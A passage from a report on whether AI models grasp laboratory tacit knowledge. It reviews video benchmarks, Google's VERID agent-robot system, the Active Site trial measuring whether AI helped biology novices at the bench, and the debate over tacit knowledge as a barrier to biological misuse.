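Four moments make six pairs. If a model orders five pairs correctly and one incorrectly, τ is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67, while random ordering averages 0. On moments from within a single state, V-JEPA scored 0.048 and Tacit scored −0.062. Neither could usefully track progress within a state, as a student must when waiting for a cross to disappear under a cloudy liquid.

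One person supplied the correct answers for three of the tasks, and most of the training videos are in English. The Tacit page advises against using the model for safety or quality control without much more testing.

### Improvised tools in CREOLab

Tacit's results suggest that knowing what objects are for can substitute for watching what someone does with them. Goto and Hasebe, at Toyota's central research laboratory, tested this with tools used for something other than their intended purpose. They interviewed seven researchers and collected 23 of these improvised uses, which are weak tacit knowledge. Thirteen were suitable for filming. One researcher sowed seeds 0.2 millimetres wide by sucking them up in water with a micropipette, because tweezers could not hold them. Another rolled a sheet of weighing paper into a funnel.

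Someone other than the original researcher re-enacted each trick on camera, and the researcher checked the result. Goto and Hasebe filmed every trick five times, with zero to four kinds of irrelevant but plausible objects on the bench, making 65 silent videos averaging 23 seconds. They used ten of the tricks for the test, in which the model had to write out the procedure, usually two to four steps.

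Every account started with 100 points. It lost 15 for a missing critical step, 12 for steps in the wrong order, 8 for an unnecessary step, and 5 or 10 for various wording errors. An account that left out one critical step and invented an unnecessary one would score 100 − 15 − 8 = 77.

| Model | Object list supplied: no extra objects | Object list supplied: four kinds | Model finds objects: no extra objects | Model finds objects: four kinds |
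|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 80.4 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5 | 81.8 | 67.4 | 73.7 | 62.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59.5 | 53.4 | 52.0 | 43.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.2 | 48.7 | 46.3 | 35.6 |

The clutter lowered every model's score, though the effect on Gemini was small enough to be due to chance. The ranking of the models is less reliable, because the same model writes an account and grades it. Goto and Hasebe say they did not set out to rank models.

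A model can also score fairly high and still make the most important mistake. In one video, someone puts a crystal in a dish and covers it with filter paper, which is the improvised part. With no extra objects on the bench, GPT-5 averaged 82.9, but its typical account left out the paper. With three kinds of extra object on the bench, including a powder, the typical account added stirring. When there was also a balance, the typical account added steps for using it.

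Misrecognising an object can have the same effect. In another video, someone separates two metal samples with weighing paper. When GPT-5 had to identify the objects itself, it called the paper "plastic film" in half of the runs and "adhesive film" in the other half. Plastic film could separate two samples, but adhesive film would stick to them. In the typical account that mentioned adhesive film, GPT-5 left out the step of placing the paper and described other actions instead.

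The effect varied a lot between tricks. GPT-5's score for winding a platinum wire around a screwdriver fell from 81.9 to 38.8 as the bench filled up, but its score for the paper funnel rose from 94.2 to 100. Ten short scenes are too few to predict how a model would do with another laboratory's tricks.

### Checking on a robot

Robotic laboratories have a more immediate use for this kind of perception, because there may be nobody watching when something goes wrong. In *A VLM-based Method for Visual Anomaly Detection in Robotic Scientific Laboratories*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used cameras on a robot's arms to take 1,001 still pictures at 20 checkpoints as the robot prepared silicone. About half the pictures showed something wrong, such as a missing container. A vision-language model had to decide whether each picture was normal.

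The same picture can be normal at one stage and wrong at another. For example, an empty rack is wrong only before the robot has taken the test tube. Lin and colleagues therefore gave the models increasing amounts of written help.

| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Background to the experiment | 41.6% | 41.6% |
| Also the current step | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| Also what to check | 67.3% | 57.4% |
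| Also what normal and abnormal look like | 79.2% | 61.4% |

The models did no better than chance, about 50%, until someone told them what to look for. As in ProtocolQA, that person had already done part of the noticing. This is less of a problem for a robot that repeats one procedure, because an engineer can write the checks once, though they will only catch faults the engineer thought of.

With the most detailed prompt, GPT-4o raised false alarms more often than the reported rate of 16.8% suggests. Lin and colleagues define this rate as a share of normal pictures, but their rates for right answers, false alarms, missed faults and uncertain answers add up to 100%, so it must be a share of all pictures. If half the pictures were normal, GPT-4o raised an alarm on about a third of the normal ones and missed about 6% of the faults. The scores also all match whole numbers of pictures out of 101,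 which suggests that the models were tested on only about a tenth of the collection.

Lin and colleagues then tried GPT-4o on a working robot as it moved a bottle between two tables. The model correctly reported no problem before and after the move. Neither check involved a fault, so the trial did not test whether GPT-4o would catch one.

Those models are now old, but another test from 2025 also had mixed results. *From Sensing to Reasoning* found that GPT models were best at seeing transparent vessels and counting objects, but no model exceeded 80% overall once it also had to follow protocols and safety rules. In several realistic scenarios, very small open models matched or beat GPT models.

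### Google's robot and its coloured water

In October 2026, Google published work in which an AI agent plans experiments, a robot runs them, and the agent uses the results to decide what to do next. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, the system that connects the agent to the robot. VERID keeps a digital twin, a constantly updated software model of the robot's bench that tracks what is in every well and which pipette tips are left. It also stores each command, the instrument readings, and video from above and from the side.

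The three published case studies use only food colouring and water. In the first, the agent had to dilute dyes by half eleven times in a row, but most of the dyes became only 1.4 to 1.5 times weaker at each step. Over eleven steps, a factor of 1.45 dilutes a dye only about 60 times, instead of the intended 2,048.

The agent saw from the measurements that something was wrong and suggested poor mixing. A human operator then watched the side-view video and found two faults. Dense dye was staying at the bottom of each well, where the robot was both mixing and drawing liquid, and some of the tips were blocked because they were pressing against the bottom. The agent's guess was partly right, but it would not have explained the blocked tips. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 millimetres and changed the mixing, each step diluted the dye by a factor of 1.92 to 1.99.

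In this case the video was valuable because a person watched it. The agent did better in the second case, where it solved the problem from measurements. The robot has eight pipetting channels in a row, but they could not all fit in the trough of dye, so the agent used seven for mixing and left the eighth dry. Later, the eighth channel gave readings 28–47% lower than the others.

The agent checked whether a faulty eighth channel explained the low reading. It tested all eight channels with dry tips and found almost no difference between them. It then repeated the mixing with the first channel left dry instead of the eighth, and the low reading moved to the first channel. The dry channel's reading was correct. The other seven read high because mixing had left a film of dye inside their tips, which added about 4.9 microlitres to a 12-microlitre dose. A person had decided which of the method's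 limitations were worth fixing, but the agent designed the diagnosis itself.

In the third case, agents had to identify the dyes in unknown mixtures using only pictures from an overhead camera. The score measures how far an agent's predicted probabilities are from the true mixture, so lower is better. One agent scored 307 and wrote notes about what had gone wrong, such as air bubbles from nearly empty wells and colours too strong for the camera. A second agent read the notes and scored 58 on a new set of mixtures.

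Delley and colleagues call this a more than five-fold improvement, but there was only one run of each kind, and the mixtures differed in difficulty. An agent with no notes had scored 85 on an earlier set. Agents limited to a single round of experiments did slightly worse with notes, scoring 162 instead of 142. The notes probably helped, but we can't tell how much from these runs.

Google has also used its agents on real molecules, and Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* reports that they found proteins that bind very tightly to cancer targets. In another project, according to the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (2026), the system first identified a molecule as better, but a control experiment showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Google calls the system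 a research prototype, and scientists still review the designs and plans and supervise the robots. The title of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests that human help is common elsewhere too.

### Recognising, explaining and performing

A laboratory instructor may spot clumsy pipetting, explain what is wrong with it, and demonstrate the right way. A person can have one of these three abilities without the others.

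ExpVid's first level and LabProc test recognition. Picking "pipetting" from four options doesn't show that a model can explain why the tip should stay off the bottom of a well, let alone keep it off the bottom. Tacit's name is slightly misleading, since it sorts clips and cannot act. CREOLab requires a description, which is closer to explanation, but an accurate list of steps can still leave out why a trick works.

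*LabInstruct* (2026) gives models 204 tasks, based on real footage that includes some from ExpVid, in which they generate a video of a laboratory procedure. This is also different from performing the procedure. A generated hand could move convincingly while the pipette delivered the wrong volume, and nobody could measure the liquid to find out.

Google's robot does perform the work, but differently from a person. A person can often feel a pipette tip touch the bottom of a well. The agent fixed the problem by setting a clearance of 1.5 millimetres, which the robot can repeat exactly. Delley and colleagues hope that recording experts' corrections will capture tacit know-how in a form machines can use. That should work well for weak tacit knowledge, such as a better height for the tip. It is less clear that it would work for loosening cells from a flask, where the right amount of force depends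 on how firmly the cells are stuck that day.

Ordinary cameras do not record force. A video of an expert using a pipette shows the thumb moving, but not the resistance at the first stop, which belongs to somatic tacit knowledge. It also does not record warmth, smell or the drag of a thick liquid on a stirring rod, although some of these leave visible traces. For instance, a thick liquid drips slowly, and a blocked tip in Google's video released no dye. Goto and Hasebe, whose own videos lack touch and sound, suggest adding both to future recordings, which could also help to train robots.

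## The Active Site trial: novices at the bench with AI help

The tests described so far score a model's own work, so they do not show whether a beginner at the bench gets further with a model's help. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks and gave about half of them access to AI models. The aim was to measure uplift, or how much better people perform a task with AI help than without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that access to AI did not raise the share of novices who completed the main sequence of tasks, though it seemed to help with parts of the work.

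### How the trial worked

Most participants in the trial were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all.

The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3, which had outscored 34 of 36 specialists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The models ran without the safety classifiers that screen biology questions for misuse. The internet group could search, watch videos and read forums, but the team blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Neither group could ask another person for help. All participants had four hours of training in AI use before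 learning which group they were in.

The five tasks were pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the team used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out the whole process. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to find a method, work out what they needed, and pick it from a list that also contained irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked, and the scientists who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

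### Success rates with and without AI

The main measure was whether a person completed all three "core" tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
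| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row compares four people with five, so one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The task rates imply that 14 people in the AI group and nine in the internet group produced the virus. Only four of those 14 had also managed the cloning, compared with five of the nine, so the AI group lost its advantage at the cloning step.

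Cell culture had the largest difference, with a P value of 0.059. If AI made no difference, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rate was 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without it, with a P value of 0.025. That second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who drop out may differ from people who stay, and Hong and colleagues tested four tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. Four independent tests of a useless aid would give at least one "significant" result about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). Some real benefit is still likely, because the AI group also succeeded at culture about six days earlier on average and with fewer attempts.

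The AI group also got further through the tasks that few people finished. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the group without AI on 21 of them. The exception was the end of the cloning task. Active Site's summary uses a coarser division and gives 16 of 17 steps.

This is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because everyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist. Hong and colleagues used a statistical model that counts each person's furthest step as a single result, and estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. They had also registered a simpler measure before the trial, which was whether people reached one intermediate milestone in each task. The AI group did better on that measure too, except in virus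 production.

### Why the trial could have missed a benefit

The trial was large for a laboratory study but too small given how few participants succeeded. Based on pilot work, the team had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the three core tasks. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference of that size 90% of the time, but only about 6% of participants completed all three tasks.

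Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the internet group's 6.6% success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%). So even if AI had nearly doubled the success rate, the trial would probably have found no significant difference.

The same uncertainty shows in the risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it:

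risk ratio = 5.2% ÷ 6.6% = 0.79

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

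Before the results were known, biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The second figure was clearly too high, since a true rate of 27% would almost never produce four successes out of 77. Their expectation that AI would multiply success by about 2.3 is still consistent with the trial, because that ratio is inside the interval. Their clearest mistake was to underestimate how hard the work would be for beginners, with or without AI.

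The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after they saw the trial's results and one another's estimates.

### Photographs, videos and cell culture

Cell culture is the task that most obviously depends on a trained eye, because someone has to judge whether the cells look healthy and whether anything else is growing among them. A beginner with a multimodal model can photograph the flask and ask the model about it. In the AI group, 60% of participants uploaded at least one image during the eight weeks.

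The other 40% seem never to have uploaded an image, but that figure may be too high because it covers only uploads to OpenAI's and Google's models. The team could not export files from Claude, which produced about a quarter of the text that the AI group received, so some of these participants may have uploaded images there. It is still surprising that so many apparently uploaded none, since the training before the trial had covered vision tools.

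People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. The odds ratio was 0.95, where 1 means no relationship, with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 1.52. This is only weak evidence that photographs are useless, because participants chose how many images to upload, and those whose cultures were going badly had the most reason to ask for help. If the models' advice rescued some of those cultures, the benefit and the bad start could cancel out in the odds ratio. The upload counts also don't show what was in the photographs or whether the models read them correctly, which is what tests such as VIALS measure.

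How much people used the models did not predict success in culture either. Usage ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments models process) and averaged 23 prompts a day.

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that sterile technique and the look of healthy cells may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text, which is plausible because such signs are hard to put into words. But YouTube was ranked above each AI model individually, and the AI group's votes could be split among several models. That group also spent more time with the models than with any single website. The survey therefore suggests that novices value video, but it is weaker evidence that they value it more than AI as a whole.

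Over the eight weeks, people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people in the AI group became less convinced that it was helping. The two groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort, so the AI group's growing doubts probably weren't just a result of finding the work harder.

Hong and colleagues write that success in cell culture was much higher than anticipated, even without AI, which challenges the belief that beginners need a mentor to learn it. When planning the trial, they had assumed a 53% success rate without AI, very close to the actual 55.3%, so the result is mainly surprising to people who held that belief. They were much further off about where AI would help, having assumed gains of 27 percentage points in cloning and 5 in culture. The AI group did slightly worse than the group without AI in cloning and 13.5 points better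 in culture.

More than half of the internet group therefore learned to keep human cells alive from web pages and videos, within eight weeks and without a teacher. The trial measured whether people got a result, using a machine to count the living cells in each sample, so it does not show that they had learned to see what an experienced biologist sees. That skill was one way to succeed, but a careful beginner could also pass by following a good procedure and never having a contaminated flask. Someone who missed the early signs of contamination could also throw the culture away and start again.

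### What SecureBio and RAND found in the notebooks

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, argue that an obvious explanation of the cloning results, that AI told people what to do but they lacked the manual skill to do it, is often wrong. They and their colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reviewed the AI group's conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks.

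Before cloning anything at the bench, participants had to choose the right DNA components from a collection and a suitable method for joining them. This is a computational problem that someone can solve at a desk, so it should suit a language model well. In the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them asked for the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 went on to succeed, so the other 44 seemed to have known what to do but failed to do it.

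But many of the 56 had requested several components, only some of which were correct, so Rodriguez and colleagues checked what each person used in their last attempt.

| Stage of the cloning task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right components in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

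So 31 of the 60 were working from a plan that could not succeed, whatever their manual skill. In the conversations, the models often gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues also reported that models frequently got sequences and materials wrong.

The novices' questions were part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues chose this decision because they expected a model to get it right given enough context. They found that the 2025 models performed badly on poorly written prompts. An experienced biologist would have known which details to include, and might have noticed that the answer made no sense. A wrong plan could therefore come from a model's mistake, a vague question or both.

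The recount covers only the AI group, so it does not show whether people without AI planned any better. People without AI succeeded at cloning about as often (18%, against 16% with AI). The models' mistakes may explain why AI gave no advantage in this task, but they are not evidence that people would have been better off without it.

### Why 41% is an upper estimate

If only 29 people reached the hands-on stage with a workable plan, the 12 who succeeded are 41% of them, compared with 21% of the original 56. Rodriguez and colleagues say that success at that stage "could be as high as 41%". They treat this as a maximum because it assumes that the rest would have done just as well with a good plan.

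They may not have. People who chose the right components were probably more careful or more knowledgeable on average, and that would help them at the bench too. If the other 31 had received a workable plan and a share *q* of them had succeeded, the rate for all 60 would have been

(12 + 31*q*) ÷ 60.

The result would be 41% if *q* were 41%, 30% if *q* were 20%, and 20% if none of the 31 had succeeded.

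Classifying people by their last attempt could also raise the figure. Suppose someone started with a good plan, failed because of clumsy technique, concluded that the plan was wrong and switched to a bad one. The recount would treat that person as a planning failure and leave them out of the 29, although their technique caused the first failure. The calculation also leaves out the 17 people who never requested materials.

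The 41% figure comes from only 29 people, so chance alone leaves a range from about 25% to 59%. It also reflects more than manual skill, because a person with a workable plan could still have followed bad advice later on. Since people could repeat the task, the figure is the share who eventually succeeded, not the chance that a single attempt would work.

The difference between the high and low estimates matters for predicting the effect of better models. If all 60 had received a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, that would have been about 25 people, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group, a substantial advantage for AI. If the other 31 would all have failed anyway, better planning advice would have changed nothing. The notebooks don't show which estimate is closer, but the truth is very likely somewhere between them.

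### From test scores to the bench

The trial's organisers chose the models partly for their scores on ProtocolQA, the Virology Capabilities Test and a set of questions about cloning. People using those models did no better at cloning than people without them. High scores evidently did not guarantee useful advice, even on a part of the task that required no manual work.

Novices can do very well with AI when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate overall as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on some tests. Yet the models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them did, so novices don't get the full benefit of the models' abilities.

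Laboratory work gives people more opportunities to lose the benefit of a model's help. Novices have to notice for themselves the kind of problem that a question writer describes to the model in ProtocolQA, and then judge the model's reply. Hong and colleagues point out that an expert can recognise an incorrect answer and ask a better follow-up question, while a novice may not know that anything is wrong.

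The trial may also underestimate what AI can do for a novice. A trial like this measures a model's ability combined with people's skill in using it, as one of its senior researchers points out in reflections published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well, and 40% apparently never tried a feature that might have helped them find out why an experiment had failed. Someone with months to practise, or with purpose-built software, might do better.

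Working scientists seem to face a milder version of the same gap. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### Whether tacit knowledge is a lasting barrier

The trial bears on an older argument about whether inexperience at the bench protects the public from people who would misuse biology. Writing for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that this protection is weaker than many people think. They think the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take days to learn and skills that take years, and they estimate how long each takes.

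| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting and sterile work | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole protocol correctly | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures, such as contamination or medium of the wrong colour | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented | Years |

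Much of the visual know-how in the tests described earlier belongs in the third row. If Jia and colleagues are right, a beginner can learn to spot a cloudy flask or a misplaced band within months, because the signs and remedies are well documented. Learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures would take years. Jia and colleagues argue that misuse may not require that level of skill.

As evidence, they cite the number of people who learn basic laboratory work, including the about 131,500 who earned US degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter the genetic engineering competition iGEM each year. These figures show that the skills are common, but most of those people had teachers. The Active Site trial is better evidence because its participants had no teachers.

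The trial supports Jia and colleagues' view on cell culture and, with some qualification, on pipetting. About 80% of participants met the full pipetting standard within eight weeks, but so few did at first that on the second day the team introduced an easier standard for moving on to other tasks. The low success rates in the later tasks fit their view less well, although those tasks also required planning, and participants had less time for some of them.

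Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who studies the history of weapons programmes, takes the opposite view. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that tacit knowledge has been a more persistent obstacle than access to information or technology. One of her examples is a Soviet plant that took five years to make a product, even though the institute that designed it had supplied detailed protocols and samples. The plant's staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three more years. Collins's laser builders had a similar experience on a smaller scale.

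She also objects to treating tacit knowledge as a list of tips somebody could write down. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not know they have it, and some belongs to teams and is lost when they break up. In her view, AI only adds to the supply of explicit instructions. A novice cannot tell whether those instructions are right, and even correct ones do not give the novice the skill to carry them out or adapt them to local conditions.

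The SecureBio and RAND recount gives her first point some support, since so many novices went to the bench with a plan that could not work. But the same evidence suggests that the obstacle may shrink. Being unable to check advice matters much less when the advice is nearly always right. Longer tasks require more reliable advice. If a procedure requires ten separate pieces of advice and each is right 95% of the time, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), though a person who can try again will do better.

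Other analysts are similarly divided. Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025) that models can already guide motivated users and that people have overstated the importance of tacit knowledge. A University of Cambridge analysis of AI-enabled threats calls the move from design to the physical world "a significant pinch point".

Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, takes a position between them. She writes that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to pipette correctly, though it looks trivial, because the right speed and pressure depend on the liquid. She considers tacit knowledge a barrier today for anyone working without a mentor, but not a permanent one. Automated laboratories can store an expert's settings, and AI could use video to correct a beginner's hand movements.

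The two camps disagree less about laboratory skill than they seem to. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement takes years, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that some tacit knowledge can be put into words. They disagree mainly about how much expert judgement a harmful project would need. The trial can't settle this, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and were given the materials, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project, which is where Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks much of the difficulty lies. The trial does show that "tacit knowledge" is too broad a term for predicting what a novice can do, since the same participants mostly succeeded at growing cells but mostly failed at cloning.

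### Evidence from 2026 models

The models in the trial are now well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models depend less on well-written prompts and no longer make several of the consequential mistakes found in the conversations. The researchers expect a new trial to find more uplift. That is reasonable for the planning part of the cloning task, but better answers to old questions do not show how often a novice with a good plan would succeed at the bench.

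As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable bench trial of 2026 models. Most recent tests of laboratory ability don't involve novices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test, run entirely in simulation, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to alter the DNA of harmless organisms and design checks on the results. BioBasicsBench uses real experimental data, but the model works from the data alone and no novice has to act on its advice.

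Timing is one reason for the shortage. The trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run, and METR counts four major model releases during the laboratory work alone. Money is a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, though a benchmark can be rerun on each new model at little extra cost. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check how informative the quicker tests are.

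The number of participants in a repeat trial would matter as much as when it was run. If AI now raised completion of the core tasks by 15 percentage points, from 6.6% to about 22%, a trial as large as the first would usually detect it. Detecting a smaller rise, from 6.6% to 12%, with 90% reliability would take roughly 490 people in each group.
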